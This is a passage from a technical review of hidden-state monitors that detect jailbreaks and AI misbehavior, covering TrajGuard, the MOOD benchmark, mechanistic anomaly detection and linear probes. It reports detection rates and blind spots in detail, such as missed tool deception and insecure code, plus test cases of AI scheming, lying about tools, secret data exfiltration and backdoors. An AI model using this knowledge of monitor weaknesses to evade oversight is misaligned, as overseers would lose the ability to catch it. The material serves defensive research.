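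3. Smooth this difference over eight steps, average it across layers, and blend it into a running score that gives 80% weight to its previous value.
4. If the running score stays above a threshold for three steps in a row, pause generation and ask the same model whether the text so far is safe. Stop if it answers "unsafe", and otherwise reset the score and continue.

Liu and colleagues applied 12 jailbreak methods to 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o judge which attacks succeeded:

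| Model | Attacks that succeed without a defense | Attacks that succeed with TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 52% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 57% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 75% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 5% |

The safety question in step 4 comes up only after the distance score crosses its threshold, so the score must have crossed it in most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. For most attack types, this happened within 18 to 33 tokens. DeepInception, which hides a request inside nested fictional scenes, took about 86 tokens, so a user could have read a paragraph of the answer by then.

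The distance score alone raises too many false alarms. On Vicuna-7B, it had a false positive rate of 18.4% on harmless prompts, and adding the safety question lowered this to about 1%. Many of those prompts were questions that sound dangerous. These questions triggered the safety question 0.47 times per prompt, compared with 0.06 for ordinary instructions. The score therefore seems to depend partly on a conversation's subject, not only on whether the answer is harmful.

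Even 0.06 is 12 times the 0.5% false positive rate that Liu and colleagues targeted by setting the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of harmless scores. Repeated scoring could explain the gap. If 0.5% of single-step scores exceed a threshold and the scores are independent, 47% of 128-token answers will exceed it at least once. Smoothing and the three-step rule reduce this figure considerably, but a monitor that scores every token still needs a threshold based on whole answers.

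The clearest benefit of the distance score is speed. When Liu and colleagues asked the safety question every 40 tokens without computing any distances, the false positive rate was the same as for the full system, but the delay per answer rose from 190 to 750 milliseconds. They didn't report how many attacks this simpler version missed, so it is unclear whether the distance score also improves detection. Some of the full system's remaining errors came from the safety question. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with a guard model that had extra training on two of the hardest attack types, DeepInception's success rate against Vicuna-7B fell from 16% to zero.

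## Why an unusual conversation is not always an unsafe one

A distance monitor measures how unusual a conversation is, but its operator usually wants to know whether the conversation is unsafe. A conversation can have either property without the other, so there are four combinations. The examples below come from MOOD, a benchmark by Feng and colleagues. "Familiar" means similar to their monitors' training data.

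| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | A knock-knock joke in English | An answer that ranks countries by intelligence, citing disputed IQ figures |
| Unusual | The same joke in Swahili | An assistant gets an error when it tries to create a playlist, then tells the user that the playlist is ready |

An operator needs to find unsafe conversations, but even a perfect anomaly detector finds only unusual ones. Suppose 1% of a service's conversations are unusual and safe, and 0.01% are unusual and unsafe. If a detector flags every unusual conversation and nothing else, only one in 101 flagged conversations will be unsafe. A better measure of unusualness can't raise that fraction, because the detector already identifies unusual conversations without error.

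### Unusual states and unusual inputs

Distance monitors don't separate the rows perfectly either, because they measure whether the model's hidden state is unusual, not whether the input is. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Mahalanobis distance on the classifier's features distinguished the dogs from images of the trained classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required features that distinguish dogs from cats, so the two produced similar hidden states.

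The relevant features may also be present but hard to pick out. For four ImageNet classifiers, Li, Lu and colleagues kept only the principal components that best separated the familiar images from one unfamiliar set. This raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those components requires examples of the unfamiliar data, and in one model the best components for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on two others.

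Even a perfect description of normal data doesn't give the best detector. In a one-dimensional example from the same paper, normal values have mean 0, unfamiliar values have mean 2, and both have Gaussian distributions with variance 1. Flagging values by their distance from 0 gives an AUROC of 0.86. Treating only high values as suspicious gives 0.92, because it avoids false alarms about normal values far below 0. But an operator would need to know in advance that the unfamiliar values tend to lie above 0.

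### How MOOD tests a monitor

Commercial guard models are hard to test on failures they have never seen, because their developers have usually trained them on a huge range of known failures. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a narrow dataset of 85,164 conversations. The prompts came from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations with AI assistants. One language model wrote answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another scored how harmful they were.

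The benchmark then tests the monitors on seven kinds of failure that the training data left out. Four have unusual prompts:

- **Jailbreaks:** the user disguises a harmful request, for example by encoding it.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant lies about a software tool that failed or doesn't exist.
- **Hidden tool use:** the assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone.
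- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with a security flaw.

The other three have familiar prompts but unusual answers:

- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning reveals a malicious plan that it wants to conceal.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of telling the truth.
- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly pushes the user toward harmful actions.

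To check that these failures were new to the monitors, Feng and colleagues used a language model as a judge to search samples of the training data for each one. The judge found matches in 0.3% to 2.9% of the guard model's training conversations for six of the failures, and in 7.8% for controlling. They attribute most of the matches to errors by the judge. The test conversations also overlapped with the training data in length and reading level, so a monitor couldn't succeed by measuring those alone.

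The jailbreak set is a less certain test of safety because the judge's definition of a jailbreak covers only the user's message, regardless of whether the answer is harmful. In one example, the user's message encodes a question about sabotaging an airplane's navigation system, but the answer only lists the system's ordinary parts. A monitor that flags this conversation has detected a strange prompt with harmful intent, even though the answer is harmless.

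The distance monitor reads the final-layer state of the trained guard model, not of the model that wrote the answers, at the last token of the conversation. Feng and colleagues don't specify whether they take it before or after the final normalization. Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations then enters a weighted sum:

combined score = guard score + λ × distance

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, without using any of the seven new failures. They set the threshold so that the combined monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

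### What the distance adds

The main results use guard models built on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. One version also adds perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's tokens are on average, here under a language model that Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on safe conversations. The table gives recall at a 1% FPR:

| Test set | Guard alone | With distance | With distance and perplexity |
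|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Reported average | 38.8% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The reported averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven new failures alone, average recall is 31.3% for the guard model, 38.1% when distance is added, and 39.2% when perplexity is added too. These gains are slightly larger than those in the reported averages, but even with both signals the monitor misses more than 60% of the new failures on average.

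The largest gain is on jailbreaks. On insecure code, the monitor with distance flags 1.8% of the bad conversations, barely more than the 1% of harmless ones it is set to flag. Perplexity helps detect sycophancy, where many of the flattering words are unusual. It helps less with tool deception, where only a few tokens are unusual and they have little effect on the average.

The improvement also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. At a 0.5% false positive rate (FPR), the guard model's reported average is 33.7%, and adding distance, perplexity or both raises it by only 1.2 to 2.3 percentage points. At a 1% FPR, the gain from adding distance is several times as large, although the paper's exact figures differ slightly between two tables. Many services would need an FPR below 0.5%.

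Most of the distance monitor's benefit depends on safety training. Feng and colleagues reported an average of 38.8% for the guard model alone. The average was 44.8% when they computed distance from the guard model's last-token states, but only 39.4% when they used states from the original Gemma model, before guard training. Because the original Gemma model is a text generator, this comparison adds to Podolskiy and colleagues' evidence that distance monitors suit guard models better than generators. A chat model's additional training might change the result.

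### Failures off the safe–unsafe axis

To see why distance helped more with some failures, Feng and colleagues projected the states of a larger guard model, built on Qwen2.5-32B, onto their main principal components. Familiar conversations mostly lay along a line, with safe ones toward one end and unsafe toward the other. Sycophantic and controlling answers also lay near this line, so the guard model could already judge many of them and the distance added little. Tool deception and insecure code lay far from the line, and adding the distance increased recall on these failures by a much larger proportion.

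Those proportional increases are misleading because the starting values were so low. In this model, recall on insecure code rose from 0.0% to 3.2%, an infinite relative increase, while recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%. The projection also doesn't explain why the monitor missed nearly all the insecure code if its states were so far from the line. Safe conversations may already vary a lot in the directions that separate those states from the line, in which case Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight. Or the guard model's score may have been so strongly "safe" that it outweighed the distance.

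Larger guard models did better overall, but not consistently. The table shows the reported average recall, which again includes familiar unsafe conversations:

| Base model | Guard alone | With distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.5% | 32.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 44.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 40.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 29.3% | 34.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0% | 38.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 36.0% | 43.6% |

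With both distance and perplexity, the smallest Qwen monitor reached 36.7%, slightly above the 36.0% of a guard model about 20 times as large. Feng and colleagues present this as evidence that adding anomaly detection can help more than using a larger model. But the smaller monitor's advantage came mostly from scheming, where the small guard model was better than the large one even before an anomaly detector was added. On controlling answers, the small monitor caught 74.2% and the large guard model caught 86.3%.

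Another option is to train the guard model on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues trained a Gemma 2 9B guard model on six of the seven new failures and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for each one. Average recall on the omitted failure was 51.8%, compared with 38.1% for the original guard model plus distance. Recall was 81.6% on scheming but only 1.9% on insecure code. The comparison favors the retrained models because some failures resemble each other, especially the two kinds of tool deception. Still, it suggests that labeled examples of related failures can be more useful than a general measure of unusualness.

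### The harmless Swahili conversations

MOOD's one test of harmless novelty is a set of 500 safe conversations machine-translated into Swahili. The Gemma 2 9B guard model flagged none of them, but adding Mahalanobis distance raised the share to 98.4%. The combined monitor flagged only 1.8% of the insecure code.

Other anomaly scores offered a better trade-off on this test. In one version, a separate language model rated its own uncertainty about whether each conversation was acceptable:

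| Monitor | Reported average recall | Safe Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard + stated uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard + distance, with 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The last row shows the main defense of the distance monitor. When Feng and colleagues added 20 safe Swahili conversations to the monitor's reference data, the false alarm rate fell from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering average recall. They argue that developers can easily remove such false alarms after confirming that the conversations are harmless.

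So few examples can have a large effect because they increase the variance in exactly the direction where Swahili differs from English. Suppose the reference data contain 40,000 conversations with variance 1 along some axis, and Swahili conversations lie 50 units out. Adding 20 of them raises the variance to about

1 + (20/40,000) × 50² = 2.25

A Swahili conversation then lies about 33 standard deviations out along that axis instead of 50. Harmful conversations in Swahili also become less unusual, so the monitor may now miss a jailbreak that translates a request into Swahili. The unchanged recall doesn't rule this out, since none of the seven failure sets was designed to test it.

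The defense works best when a harmless novelty is common. If a service launches in Kenya, thousands of similar alarms will arrive together, and a reviewer who reads Swahili can quickly find 20 safe examples. It works much less well for the many novelties that are rare, such as an obscure programming language or a family's private slang. No one can list all of these in advance, and some will never produce 20 examples. The Swahili test was also unusually easy to correct because the 20 added examples came from the same translation process as the test conversations, whereas real Swahili speakers mix languages, use dialects and discuss local subjects.

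Until someone corrects the reference data, the cost falls on the people whose conversations are unfamiliar.

### Looking for an unusual mechanism

Another approach is to look for unusual processing inside the model rather than unusual inputs. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center, uses the example of a diamond in a vault. A machine-learning system predicts what the vault's cameras will show. It might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because someone will tamper with the cameras. The prediction looks the same in both cases, but the system reaches it differently. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to flag an output whose internal cause differs from those in trusted cases. In principle, a Swahili joke would pass this test if the model produced it in the same way as an English one.

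Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether hidden states reveal such differences. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1 to answer as correctly as possible when the prompt contained a name such as Alice, and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when it contained a name such as Bob. The rule could still produce a right answer, but for the wrong reason. The tasks included arithmetic, science questions, city populations and judging the sentiment of a text.

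The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like ones, so a good detector had to flag the faulty reasoning without flagging questions just because they were harder or used new names. This test is much closer to what an operator needs than one that compares anomalies only with familiar examples.

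One detector computed the Mahalanobis distance of residual-stream states from the trusted data at various layers, so the results aren't specific to the final layer. Its average AUROC was 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. These averages conceal large differences between tasks, shown here by the mean AUROC across layers:

| Task | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.891 | 0.925 |
| Subtraction | 0.899 | 0.907 |
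| Population | 0.867 | 0.504 |
| Sentiment | 0.597 | 0.532 |
| Science questions | 0.464 | 0.419 |

Some of Llama's low scores occurred because there was nothing to detect. On science questions and two other tasks, it hadn't learned to behave differently for Alice and Bob on the hard questions. It had learned to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, but the detector still performed little better than chance on them. EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group behind the study, called these results discouraging in *MAD research update 2*. The group concluded that a model can develop practically important anomalous behavior that the group's methods don't reliably detect, and it gave the work lower priority.

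Harmless changes may also have distorted the detectors' results. On science questions, the correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. A correct answer to a hard question could therefore look less normal than a wrong one, which may be why the AUROC fell below 0.5 for Mistral. Such a shift doesn't always prevent detection, since the AUROC on the population task was 0.867 despite a similar reversal. Detection was usually easier in an earlier version with only one Alice and one Bob, probably because the detector could recognize the unfamiliar name.

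### Why a real difference can have a small distance

Johnston and colleagues found that success depended largely on how far apart the two kinds of state were. They measured this by

separation = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / total variance

where the μ's are the mean states for the two groups and the total variance adds up the variance in every direction. No detector performed well when the separation was below 0.01, and few performed badly when it was above 0.1.

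A simple calculation gives similar limits. Suppose the states have 4,096 dimensions, as in both models, and vary normally with variance 1 in each. At a separation of 0.01, the squared gap between the two groups' means is about 41, so the means are about 6.4 standard deviations apart. A probe along the right direction could tell the groups apart almost perfectly. But even without the gap, a state's squared Mahalanobis distance averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 91. Adding 41 to that average lets the distance separate the groups with an AUROC of only about 0.63. At a separation of 0.1, the AUROC is above 0.99.

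Changing the formula for unusualness didn't solve this problem. Johnston and colleagues also tried the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around a state and around nearby trusted states. Across tasks and layers, its AUROC correlated at 0.97 with that of Mahalanobis distance. Counting newly active features in a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks states into simpler components, gave a correlation of 0.99. Detectors based on how parts of the model affected the answer correlated less with Mahalanobis distance and sometimes worked where it failed, but they weren't better overall.

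Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare how outputs respond to changes in the model's weights instead of measuring distances between states. They make many small random changes to the weights and record how each one affects the model's loss on a new output and on trusted examples. If the losses tend to rise and fall together, the outputs probably depend on the same mechanism. The method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 for several kinds of backdoor that researchers had deliberately planted in language models, in which a hidden trigger makes the model misbehave. In image models, the method also flagged images that were merely unfamiliar, so it may still confuse harmless novelty with misbehavior.

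### Judging many conversations together

Anomalies are easier to detect in a batch if they all move the states in the same direction. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports better results from scoring whole batches than from scoring single examples. In the later study, the best batch method looked for directions in which unlabeled test data varied more than trusted data. Its average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama, compared with 0.816 and 0.741 for Mahalanobis distance alone.

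*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a related use of hidden states. One system continues to screen individual prompts, while another monitors the stream of attacks for a change in the distribution of their representations. An operator who sees such a change can investigate a new source of jailbreaks or recalibrate the monitor, but the change does not imply that any particular prompt is harmful.

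The batch approach detects anomalies only when there are enough of them to change the overall distribution. In the 4,096-dimensional example, if half the conversations in the batch use Bob's faulty reasoning, the variance along the direction between the two means rises from 1 to about 11. If only one conversation in 10,000 uses it, the variance rises to 1.004.

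## Detecting jailbreaks with probes at the last layer and earlier ones

Scoring conversations in batches makes anomalies easier to find, but an operator who wants to stop a particular jailbreak has to score one prompt at a time. A linear probe trained on labeled examples can help by finding a direction that separates malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probe ignores random variation in other directions, which can obscure the difference when using Mahalanobis distance.

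### How a probe follows from two distances

Suppose states from benign prompts (B) and malicious prompts (M) follow Gaussian distributions with different means and the same covariance matrix Σ. The density of each group at a state x is a constant times exp(−d²/2), where d is the Mahalanobis distance from that group's mean. The constant depends only on Σ, so it is the same for both groups. By Bayes' rule, the log of the odds that x is malicious is

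log odds = (d_B² − d_M²)/2 + log(n_M/n_B)

where n_M/n_B is the ratio of malicious to benign prompts in the traffic. As in the contrastive monitor, the quadratic terms of the two distances cancel, which leaves

log odds = w·x + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ_M − μ_B)

Here b collects everything that doesn't depend on x.

Logistic regression has the same linear form but fits w and b directly to the labels. The operator therefore doesn't have to estimate the 8.4 million entries of the covariance matrix, and the groups don't have to be Gaussian as long as a flat boundary separates them reasonably well. The simpler difference-in-means probe leaves out Σ⁻¹ and sets w = μ_M − μ_B, which amounts to comparing squared Euclidean distances to the two means.

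The offset b depends on the ratio of malicious to benign prompts in the training data, so a probe's probabilities are valid only for traffic with the same ratio. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of each gives a prompt a 90% probability of being malicious, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one real prompt in 10,000 is malicious, the correct odds are about 9 to 10,000, a probability of 0.09%. The ranking of prompts stays the same, but a threshold of 50% now flags prompts whose correct probability of being malicious is as low as 0.01%.

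### What the labels tie a probe to

The vector w reflects every difference between the two training groups, including those unrelated to harm. For example, suppose a state has two coordinates with variance 1, the first tracking how harmful a request is and the second its phrasing. The benign training prompts average (0, 0). The malicious ones come from a dataset with a distinctive style and average (1, 4). Then w = (1, 4), and the boundary halfway between the means lies at w·x = 8.5.

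This probe correctly classifies 98% of prompts that resemble the training data. But it flags about 97% of harmless prompts in the malicious dataset's style, which average (0, 4), and only 3% of malicious prompts in the benign dataset's style, which average (1, 0).

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found a similar pattern in seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, on the final-layer state at the last prompt token (before the final normalization, according to their formula). Accuracy exceeded 98% on new prompts from the training datasets but often collapsed on other datasets. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, as the benign training data:

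| Malicious training data | Same datasets | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench (malicious) | AdvBench (malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

A larger model didn't help. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions flagged 0.5% of HarmBench prompts and 0.4% of AdvBench prompts. This may be because ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while most HarmBench and AdvBench prompts are instructions, like those in Alpaca. A probe that had partly learned to separate questions from instructions would classify those prompts as benign.

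To test the role of phrasing, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still flagged about 79% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts. When GPT-4o then rephrased these harmless prompts, the share fell to 4%. Individual words also affected the probes, which had false positive rates of 40% to 80% on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a Python process".

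A probe can score well on an easy test set without detecting harm. Wang and colleagues found that a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short word sequences, usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the training datasets. *harmfulness directions in olmo*, a LessWrong post, reports AUROCs of about 0.9 or more against Alpaca prompts even for model checkpoints close to random initialization. These checkpoints have learned almost nothing about harm, so the probe was probably relying on a few distinctive tokens. Operators can check for this by testing a probe on an untrained copy of the model. If it does equally well there, its score on the trained model is no evidence that the model represents harmfulness.

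### Other results at the last layer

Two further papers report that attacks are easy to separate from normal prompts near the output. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) studied 11 models and found that linear separation became more pronounced in deeper layers. They then trained a small neural network on final-layer states as a guardrail, which substantially raised refusal rates on malicious queries and prompt injections that had bypassed both the model's safety training and external filters. The last layer can therefore retain some sign of an attack even when the model fails to refuse. The guardrail is less useful if it also refuses many harmless prompts.

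In *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the attention and MLP steps of the last block in Llama-2-7b-chat. Using 400 normal and 400 jailbreak prompts, they measured a distance based on the correlation between activation vectors. It averaged 0.333 between normal and jailbreak prompts, compared with 0.167 among normal prompts. This is evidence about steps inside the last block, which contribute to the final-layer state but don't make up all of it.

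Their detector ranks the attention and MLP steps throughout the model, not just in the last block, by how much their average activations differ between normal and attack prompts. It then feeds the activations from the top-ranked steps at the last prompt token into a small neural network. Using a quarter of the steps in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it correctly classified 99.3% of harmless test prompts and at least 99.3% of the prompts from each of four attack sources. However, all the harmless prompts came from a version of Alpaca, and all four attack sources also supplied training data. Experiments by Wang and colleagues show that such high accuracy may not carry over to other prompts.

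### Retraining the last layer

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested a design closer to practical use in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They aimed to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons without the computation that a large separate guard model requires. The training data were about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The test included about 6,500 harmful prompts, of which 2,500 came from people who had obtained harmful responses from other Claude models. Many of the harmless test prompts sounded harmful.

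The performance measure was the area under a curve of recall against FPR, with FPR on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. On this scale, the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%, whereas ordinary AUROC gives the lower range almost no weight. The table compares each detector with separate classifiers and gives each classifier's size as its compute relative to the chat model's. These compute figures are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential.

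| Detector | Extra computation | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average state | 0.1% | Below a 0.6% classifier |
| Probe with a moving average of scores | 0.1% | Between a 2% and a 9% classifier |
| Probe after an added question | 3% | Between a 2% and a 9% classifier |
| One retrained final layer | 4.25% | Slightly above a 25% classifier |

The three probes read intermediate layers and differ in how they combine tokens. Averaging the states dilutes a short harmful passage: three bad tokens in a 1,000-token prompt make up only 0.3% of the average. The moving-average probe scores each token separately, then updates

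average at token t = 0.5 × score at token t + 0.5 × previous average

and takes the highest value. Three consecutive tokens with a score of 1 raise the average from 0 to 0.875, however long the prompt is. The third probe appends a question asking whether the text contains harmful biological information and reads the state at the end of that question, so that the model itself gathers the relevant evidence there.

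The retrained layer is a copy of the model's last block, trained to predict "harmful" or "not" after a similar question. It takes the same input as the original block and doesn't use the original final-layer state. The result shows that a single block can extract enough information from the states entering it to classify harm well, but not that the original block's output would support equally good classification.

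Retraining the last 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining only the last one. Cunningham and colleagues also mention early experiments in which linear probes stayed accurate "right up until the final layer", but this wording doesn't make clear whether the probes were also accurate at the final layer itself.

A detector that uses little computation can also select which prompts to send to a larger classifier. If the moving-average probe uses 0.1% as much computation as the chat model and passes on 5% of harmless prompts, and the second classifier uses as much as the chat model, then screening harmless prompts takes an average of 0.1% + 5% = 5.1% of the chat model's computation. In the experiments, the best two-stage systems reduced computation more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. But a prompt that the first stage misses never reaches the second,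 and the people who wrote the attack prompts in the test were not trying to fool these detectors.

### The same probe at different depths

A fair comparison between layers needs the same models, prompts and type of probe throughout. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, provide one for nine chat models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and seven safety benchmarks. They read the last prompt token at every layer and trained a logistic regression on each. The "best layer" below is the one that did best on a validation portion of the training data, and Geometry-Lite is their method for combining all layers. The figures are AUROCs averaged over three models per family:

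| Model family | Final layer | Best single layer | Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.935 | 0.949 | 0.955 |
| Qwen3 | 0.925 | 0.929 | 0.952 |

Over all nine models, the averages are 0.933, 0.941 and 0.955. For Llama and Qwen, the gap between the final layer and the best single layer is no larger than the typical variation between training runs. For all three Gemma models, the gap is about 0.015.

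The pattern is similar on the three benchmarks that Sim and Park had designated in advance as hard. In the three Gemma models, the layer that did best on a validation set beat the final layer by 0.02 to 0.03 AUROC. But in the two smaller Llama models, the final layer did slightly better than that layer, with AUROCs of 0.852 against 0.848 and 0.888 against 0.875.

Geometry-Lite computes three scores at each layer: whether the prompt's hidden state is closer to the safe or the unsafe mean, whether it is closer to safe or unsafe neighbors, and which side of a linear probe's boundary it falls on. It then summarizes the scores across layers in 39 numbers and applies logistic regression to them. Most of the useful information was how far a prompt lay on the unsafe side and in how many layers. Leaving out the features that measure movement between layers and the shape of the path lowered the AUROC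 only from 0.955 to 0.954.

At low false positive rates, combining layers helps more than the AUROC suggests. This is also true on the hard benchmarks at 5% FPR, where recall rises by 4.9 percentage points, and at 3% FPR, but the benefit there nearly disappears at 1% FPR:

| | Best single layer | Geometry-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at 5% FPR, all benchmarks | 68.6% | 75.0% |
| Recall at 1% FPR, all benchmarks | 34.1% | 40.9% |
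| Recall at 3% FPR, hard benchmarks | 34.0% | 38.0% |
| Recall at 1% FPR, hard benchmarks | 20.0% | 20.6% |

Both methods miss about four in five unsafe prompts in the last row, so the choice of layers matters much less there than the difficulty of the prompts.

The choice of probe matters when the prompts come from a new source. Sim and Park also trained probes on six benchmarks and tested them on the seventh. The best single-layer probe averaged 0.842 on the unseen benchmark. A combination of difference-in-means probes from all layers averaged 0.889, although it had scored lower than the single-layer probe on familiar benchmarks (0.911 against 0.941). A combination of logistic regressions also reached 0.889, so part of the gain comes from using many layers.

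Still, the simpler boundaries generalized better to the hardest unseen benchmarks. Relative to the spread within each group, logistic regression separated the two training groups about 2.6 times as widely as the difference in means did. But on the hard benchmarks, logistic regression kept only 31% of its separation, while the difference in means kept 92%. This may be because the formula for w multiplies by Σ⁻¹, which amplifies small differences between the groups in directions with little variance. Some of these differences may be quirks of the training datasets, and the difference-in-means probe doesn't amplify them.

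### Two entropy scores, two answers about depth

Nikolenko and colleagues concluded that the signal of harmful prompts is strongest in intermediate layers and degrades at the last one. Their monitor uses only the entropies they computed by applying the unembedding matrix at each layer, so it needs no trained classifier. One of their trend scores is Kendall's τ, the share of all pairs of token positions in which entropy rises minus the share in which it falls. It ranges from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise.

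Whether the last layer looks worse depends on how one summarizes the entropy. The table gives AUROCs at about 69% depth and at the last layer, averaged over six pairings of harmful and ordinary prompts:

| Model | Kendall trend, 69% depth | Kendall trend, last layer | Mean entropy, 69% depth | Mean entropy, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.798 | 0.718 | 0.663 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.752 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.919 |
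| Gemma-7b | 0.796 | 0.458 | 0.657 | 0.638 |

The Kendall trend falls below chance at Gemma's last layer but barely changes in Qwen3. Mean entropy is strongest at the last layer in Llama and Qwen3, where it also beats the Kendall trend from the intermediate layer, but it is weak at every depth in Gemma. Even within one paper, the best layer depends on which statistic is computed from the hidden states.

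The figures for mean entropy come from the appendix, which may overstate them. The Kendall trend at Gemma's last layer has an AUROC of 0.553 there, but 0.458 elsewhere. All the legible AUROCs in the appendix are above 0.5, as one would expect if each score's direction had been reversed whenever it did worse than chance. A real monitor needs a direction fixed in advance. Reversing the direction would probably make little difference to values as high as 0.912, but it would make weak scores look better than they are.

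The comparison also reflects how predictable intermediate states appear when decoded with the unembedding matrix more than how much information they contain. Training fits that matrix to the final normalized state, and Nikolenko and colleagues acknowledge that applying it to earlier layers distorts the predictions. Probes trained separately at each layer don't have this problem, and with them Sim and Park found much smaller differences between the last layer and the best one.

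### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

All the entropy results above use ordinary harmless prompts. The benign half of JailbreakBench contains prompts that resemble harmful requests in subject and wording. With these as the harmless set, the AUROC of the Kendall trend at the intermediate layer fell below chance in all three models, to 0.351 in Llama, 0.417 in Qwen3 and 0.320 in Gemma. Another trend score, the share of steps between neighboring tokens in which entropy moves in the "harmful" direction, had an AUROC of 0.090 in Llama against StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. An AUROC that low means the score separates the two sets very well but ranks them in the wrong order, so it must reflect some consistent difference between the datasets other than harm, possibly length or style.

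Some of the benign labels are debatable. One prompt labeled benign but scored as harmful, "Write an email that prompts a user for their login credentials", could come from a developer or a scammer. Nikolenko and colleagues argue that the collapse reflects an overlap between benign and harmful prompts, and that most users' harmless prompts are routine requests. That may be true of average traffic, but nurses, security researchers and crime novelists regularly make borderline requests, and their prompts would produce many of a monitor's false alarms.

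Probes trained on labeled data can do much better on this kind of prompt. When Sim and Park left JailbreakBench out of training, the best single-layer probe still separated its harmful and benign prompts with an AUROC of 0.832, and the combination of difference-in-means probes reached 0.937. Nikolenko and colleagues took their harmful prompts from other datasets, so the tests aren't identical, but the results suggest that the hidden states contain information about whether a prompt is harmful that the entropy trends don't capture.

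The results on XSTest seem to conflict even more sharply. Wang and colleagues' last-layer probes flagged 40% to 80% of its harmless prompts, while Sim and Park's single-layer probes, which were not trained on XSTest, separated its safe and unsafe prompts with an AUROC of 0.975. Differences in training data and metrics could explain much of this. Wang and colleagues trained each probe on one benign and one malicious dataset, so the probe could use any difference in style between them as a shortcut. Sim and Park trained on six benchmarks at once, which makes a single shortcut less useful. The metrics also respond differently to a new dataset. If it raises all scores by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same, but the false positive rate at the old threshold may rise steeply.

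### Detecting the request or its wrapping

A jailbreak prompt often combines a forbidden request with text meant to get it past the model's safety training. A monitor can react to either part, and the two may be easiest to detect at different layers.

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, use no labeled attacks. Their monitor looks at the change δ in the hidden state from each layer to the next, at the last prompt token, and proceeds as follows:

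1. On 200 clean examples, compute the mean and standard deviation of every coordinate of δ at each layer.
2. For a new prompt, compute a Mahalanobis distance with diagonal covariance at each layer.
3. Treat these distances as a new vector, with one entry per layer, and compute its Mahalanobis distance from the clean examples, using shrinkage.
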